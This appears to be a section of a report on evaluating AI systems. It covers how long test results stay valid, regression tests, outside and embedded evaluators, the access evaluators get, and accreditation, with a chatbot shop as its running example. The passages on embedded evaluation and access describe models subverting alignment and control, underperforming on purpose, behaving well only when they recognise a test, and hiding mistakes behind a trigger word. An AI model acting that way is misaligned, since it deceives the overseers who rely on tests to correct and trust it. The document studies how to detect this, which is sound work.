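Each result applies to one system under specific conditions. Staufer and colleagues suggest that reports should name the changes that would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training, new components or a new setting. For the shop, the main changes are as follows.

| Change | Example | Results that need retesting |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer replaces the model | All of them |
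| New tools | The assistant can now open loyalty accounts | All disclosure tests, because it has more data to reveal |
| New system prompt | The shop tells the assistant to be more helpful | All disclosure tests |
| New safeguards | An update changes what the filter blocks | Tests with the filter on, but not those with it off |
| New users | More customers ask about gifts | The disclosure rate in ordinary use |
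| New attack methods | Someone publishes a better trick | The impostor test, even if the assistant is unchanged |

Reassuring results tend to expire sooner than worrying ones. A better harness can show that a model is able to break into a network when earlier tests suggested it was not, but once a break-in is recorded, later tests can't change the fact that that version was capable of it.

A change in users can be easy to miss because nobody has altered the system. The shop's estimate of 0.6 disclosures per 1,000 conversations assumes that only 2% of them involve a second customer. If Christmas gifts raise that share to 4%, the rate doubles to 1.2 per 1,000, above the shop's limit. The rate reaches the limit at a share of 3.3%, so the shop could plan to retest whenever the share passes 3%.

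### Regression tests and triggers

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Testers run the same items on the old and new versions under the same conditions and compare the results item by item. El Filali and Bedar explain that the change in score matters more than the absolute score. If a model suddenly loses 20 points on a familiar benchmark after an update to its training data, something has probably gone wrong.

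The shop might collect 300 conversations, including 100 in which an earlier version disclosed data and the current one does not. It runs each conversation five times, which still gives a fault that appears in 10% of runs only a 41% chance of showing up. Before looking at the results, it decides that any disclosure will block the update and that the share of problems resolved may fall by at most 3 percentage points.

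Passing the regression test is not enough to renew the shop's original claim. The test covers only 300 different conversations, so even with no disclosures, the cautious upper bound on the disclosure rate is about 1%, ten times the shop's limit. The engineers may also have tuned the assistant to these cases. The shop could therefore use the regression test alone after a small change to the website's layout, but repeat the full 6,000-conversation replay after switching to a new model.

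The shop should list in advance which changes require which tests, to avoid arguing over each update. It also needs triggers for unannounced changes. It could run 200 fixed questions on the hosted model every week, and retest after any confirmed disclosure to a real customer. A fixed expiry date covers whatever these checks miss. There is little official guidance on choosing such triggers. After three workshops and a literature review on monitoring AI systems after launch, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

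A claim should include an expiry date and a list of events that would make it expire sooner. An expired claim may still be true, but the organization making it no longer has current evidence for it and should retest or stop making the claim.

### A sample report entry

The shop could report its replay in the form below. The official who asks eight months later would see from the last row that the result has expired, and could use the annex to check whether it was sound when the shop relied on it.

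| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3.2 reveals another customer's name, contact details, address or order in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with logged-in customers about orders, deliveries or refunds. |
| System | Version 3.2 as shipped, with live filters and a copy of the order database from 1 November 2026. |
| Test | Replay 1.0.0, run once on 2–6 November 2026. We drew 6,000 English conversations at random from the past year, in proportion to topic. |
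| Scoring | Staff read every transcript. They caught all 50 disclosures that we had planted as a check. |
| Found | One disclosure in 6,000 conversations, with a 95% upper bound of 0.8 per 1,000. This supports the claim. The assistant resolved 84% of customers' problems. In a separate sample of 1,000 conversations involving a second customer, it disclosed data in 30. |
| Exclusions and departures | Twelve runs crashed, none after a disclosure, and we reran them. We made no changes to the plan dated 20 October. |
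| Not shown | We did not test other languages or how customers respond to the assistant itself. This result does not cover impostors, who obtained data in 5 of 100 scenarios in a separate test. |
| Withheld | Transcripts and impostors' methods are in a confidential annex, which the data protection authority can inspect. |
| Valid until | 30 April 2027, or earlier if we change the model, instructions, tools or filters, if we confirm a disclosure to a real customer, or if more than 3% of conversations involve a second customer. |

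## Who runs the tests and who checks them

The shop chose its own tests, ran them and wrote the report. An official who reads it has to trust that the transcripts are genuine and that nobody left out a worse result. Much of the published evidence about frontier models has the same weakness, because it comes from the companies that sell them.

### Kinds of assessment

People often call any check by outsiders an "audit", but outsiders can do several different jobs, and each supports a different conclusion.

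| Kind of assessment | Example for the shop | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own testing | The shop replays 6,000 conversations | How the assistant behaved, in great detail | Whether the shop missed or left out something |
| Outside testing | A security firm runs its own impostor attacks | A result that doesn't depend on the shop's choice of tests | Whether the shop's published figures are right |
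| Verification | A statistician rescores some of the shop's transcripts and recalculates the upper bound | Whether the shop's conclusion follows from its evidence | Failures that the shop's tests could not reveal |
| Process audit | An auditor checks whether the shop ran its required tests before every update | Whether the shop did what it said it would do | Whether the required tests are any good |

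A developer's own staff know the model best and can start testing before training ends. Apollo Research gives two reasons not to rely on them alone. First, it has the impression that the teams correcting a model's behaviour are rushed and have little commercial reason to look for problems customers would never notice. Second, even careful internal tests may not convince anyone outside the company, because the evidence is often too sensitive to publish. An outside evaluator can examine that evidence confidentially and publish only the conclusion.

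METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are examples of verification. In May, METR (2026) found that a section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of its model, but METR considered the survey little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

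Verifiers can check only what the developer gives them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could assess the report's reasoning but not the raw data behind it. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

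METR has been careful with the word "audit", and stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. AISI thinks the science of evaluation is too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

### How access limits conclusions

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With *black-box* access, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information and limited retraining. *White-box* access gives evaluators the model's full internal state and more freedom to retrain it.

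| What evaluators get | What it allows | What they can't easily tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| A version with fewer safeguards | Testing ability without refusals or filters | Whether a low score reflects inability or refusal |
| Reasoning traces | Reading how the model approached the task | Whether it showed signs of underperforming on purpose |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model to do the task | Whether it has abilities that prompts failed to bring out |
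| Activations | Looking for internal signs of deception or test awareness | Whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test |
| Training information | Aiming tests at what the model has learned | Whether it has already seen the test items |
| The developer's own results | Comparing them with the outside result | Whether the developer found something worse |
| Several weeks | Building new tests, fixing faults and repeating runs | Whether a better test would have changed the result |

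Deeper access can also save a great deal of testing. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the dangerous answer "yes" to a question. Evaluators with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. If they can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, they can read the figure from a single attempt. This works for one-word answers but not for long ones, which have too many possible wordings.

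Limited access mainly weakens reassuring results, because a tester with more access might have found a failure that others missed.

Developers can share some information without handing over documents. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is better than no information, but METR still had to trust OpenAI's statement.

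### The Code of Practice on outside evaluators

Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must evaluate a model's systemic risks themselves and also have qualified, independent outsiders do so. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

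The Code requires "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it does not spell these out. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

- Level 1, for "best practice", is black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update.
- Level 2, for "the state of the art", is grey-box access with substantial information, such as how the developer ran its own tests. It might suit a model with a large jump in ability.
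- Level 3, for "more innovative" processes, is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a release decision that depends on the result.

These levels are the researchers' interpretation, and the AI Office may read the Code differently.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues describe this as a requirement. They report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer period can delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time, so that evaluators test a different version from the one it releases.

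### The promises of September 2026

Tests of a finished model can miss what happened while the developer was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that after details of the incident became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff.

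On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. They control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disagree in public.
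- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only to protect interests such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety, and only within a time limit.
- The company cannot retaliate against unflattering findings, for example through lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff.

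*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### Checking a developer's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Apollo is most concerned about *subversion*, in which a model tries to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make:

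- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it during use inside the company.
- The developer would detect reasoning about it.

Evaluators need to see training data and reward signals to check the claim about training, and logs of what the models did inside the company to check the claim about internal use.

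Such claims are easier to falsify than to verify. Suppose the company's models carried out 10 million internal tasks, and evaluators read a random 3,000 and found no attempt at subversion. By the rule of three, the rate of attempts is probably below 1 in 1,000, so there could still have been up to 10,000 of them. An automated search of all the logs could lower that limit, but only for the kinds of attempts it can detect.

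In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees value in this kind of work but worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either. Companies do not usually make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Apollo's design would help with the first problem by requiring developers to state their claims, but evaluators would still have to develop the measurement methods.

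### What companies have done since

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR published its assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic three weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. But METR had the right to disclose Anthropic's redactions,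 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing assessments by four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining the four areas in its list of claims. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a form of training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.

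Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in enough detail to compare them with the Forum's conditions.

| Forum's condition | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| Independence | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report. OpenAI pays for computing and must approve the staff. |
| Several organisations | OpenAI chose four. |
| Transparency | Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. |
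| No retaliation | Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It does not mention protection from lawsuits. |
| Access like senior staff | Transluce says its access is not comparable to that of employees. |

Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further rule that Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain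 how that limits its conclusions.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilots will run into 2027, so it is too early to judge their results.

### Illinois's audits

Embedded evaluation is still mostly voluntary. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law's main requirement is an annual independent audit of safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

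The Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column, objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Financial auditors can give an opinion on a company's accounts because they have agreed accounting rules, a right to see the records, and a shared idea of which errors are large enough to matter. An AI auditor would need equivalents:

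- requirements specific enough to check, such as "run this test before every release" instead of "test thoroughly";
- the developer's signed statement of which requirements it met, and over what period;
- records and staff that the auditor chooses, not only those the developer offers;
- a rule for which departures are serious;
- the freedom to withhold an opinion if the evidence is incomplete.

Suppose the shop's policy requires a regression test before every update, and it skipped the test for 6 of 60 updates in a year. An auditor who checked 25 updates at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one omission. The auditor wouldn't need to know anything about language models to do this, but judging whether the test was adequate takes much more expertise. If auditors only compare developers' conduct with their own policies, a developer with a lenient policy could pass easily.

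### Payment and allegiances

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid offending that developer. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR received free tokens. Evaluators that work without payment depend on donors instead, and may be able to take on less work.

Money can create conflicts of interest in other ways. Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under test. Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises the question of what other business the two companies do together. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz also says Goodfire's work looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

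Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also faced attacks over close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members consider AI a possible cause of global catastrophe. People who hold that view might read ambiguous evidence too pessimistically, and they might also be too gentle with friends who work at AI companies. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't clearly show either bias, since METR has both rejected one of the company's arguments and agreed that a risk was low. Allegiances matter most when the evidence is secret, because readers then have to rely mostly on their trust in the evaluator. Embedding organisations with different outlooks, as the Forum recommends, would reduce the problem.

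### Scarce staff and security risks

METR and Apollo have taken part in many of the outside assessments of leading models, and both are now embedding staff at OpenAI. GovAI recommends covering at least three areas at each developer: monitoring of internal AI agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment. If each area needed three full-time people, covering ten developers would take 90 people. Apollo argues that outside evaluators can make good use of rare skills by working for several developers, but a mistake in one evaluator's method could then affect several companies' results.

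Evaluators who work for several companies may also reveal one company's secrets to another. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as a new training method. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. Technical controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering a short secret and repeating it elsewhere, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

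Attackers may target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Embedding evaluators with the developer can reduce this risk, because they work on its premises and equipment instead of receiving copies of sensitive material.

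### Whether findings change decisions

Outside evaluation does little for safety if developers ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examines how companies have publicly responded to these evaluations. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

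They found no adequate public response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They counted a response as adequate only if the company documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The analysis shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company acted on a significant finding, which is a serious weakness when the company cites outside testing as a reason to trust it. A developer might fix a problem quietly, or announce a new safeguard without saying who prompted it, so the share of significant findings that companies acted on could in principle be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

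The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in the food, drug and transport industries. One of the researchers, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the access study and GovAI's paper, and signed the Forum's letter. Much of the case for deeper outside scrutiny therefore comes from a small, overlapping group.

### Accreditation and comparisons between laboratories

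In accreditation, a recognised body checks whether a laboratory has the staff, methods and impartiality to carry out a certain kind of test. Testing laboratories in other fields commonly work to the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which also calls for them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. Accreditation would help a regulator or a company without technical staff choose an evaluator, but it would not guarantee that any particular result is right.

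A comparison between laboratories measures how much a result depends on who ran the test. Suppose three evaluators each make 200 impostor attempts on the same version of the shop's assistant, and count 8, 10 and 40 disclosures. The third count is too far from the others to be explained by chance. When the evaluators exchange transcripts, they find that 12 of the 40 were delivery dates, which the other two had not counted as disclosures. Chance still can't explain the remaining 28, so the third evaluator's attacks were probably stronger, and the others had underestimated the danger. Evaluators can make such comparisons only if they record their methods in compatible ways, which is one reason ISED wants common principles for disclosure.

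An organiser could also give ten evaluators a model with a planted flaw, such as a habit of hiding mistakes whenever a certain word appears. If only three found it, a clean report from any one of them would be weak evidence that another model has no such flaw. This would be especially useful for tests of hidden misbehaviour, where evaluators otherwise have no known answer to compare their results with. Accreditation for those tests would be premature, because there is no agreed method yet for an accrediting body to check. Accreditation could start sooner for simpler tests, such as whether a customer-service assistant discloses personal data.
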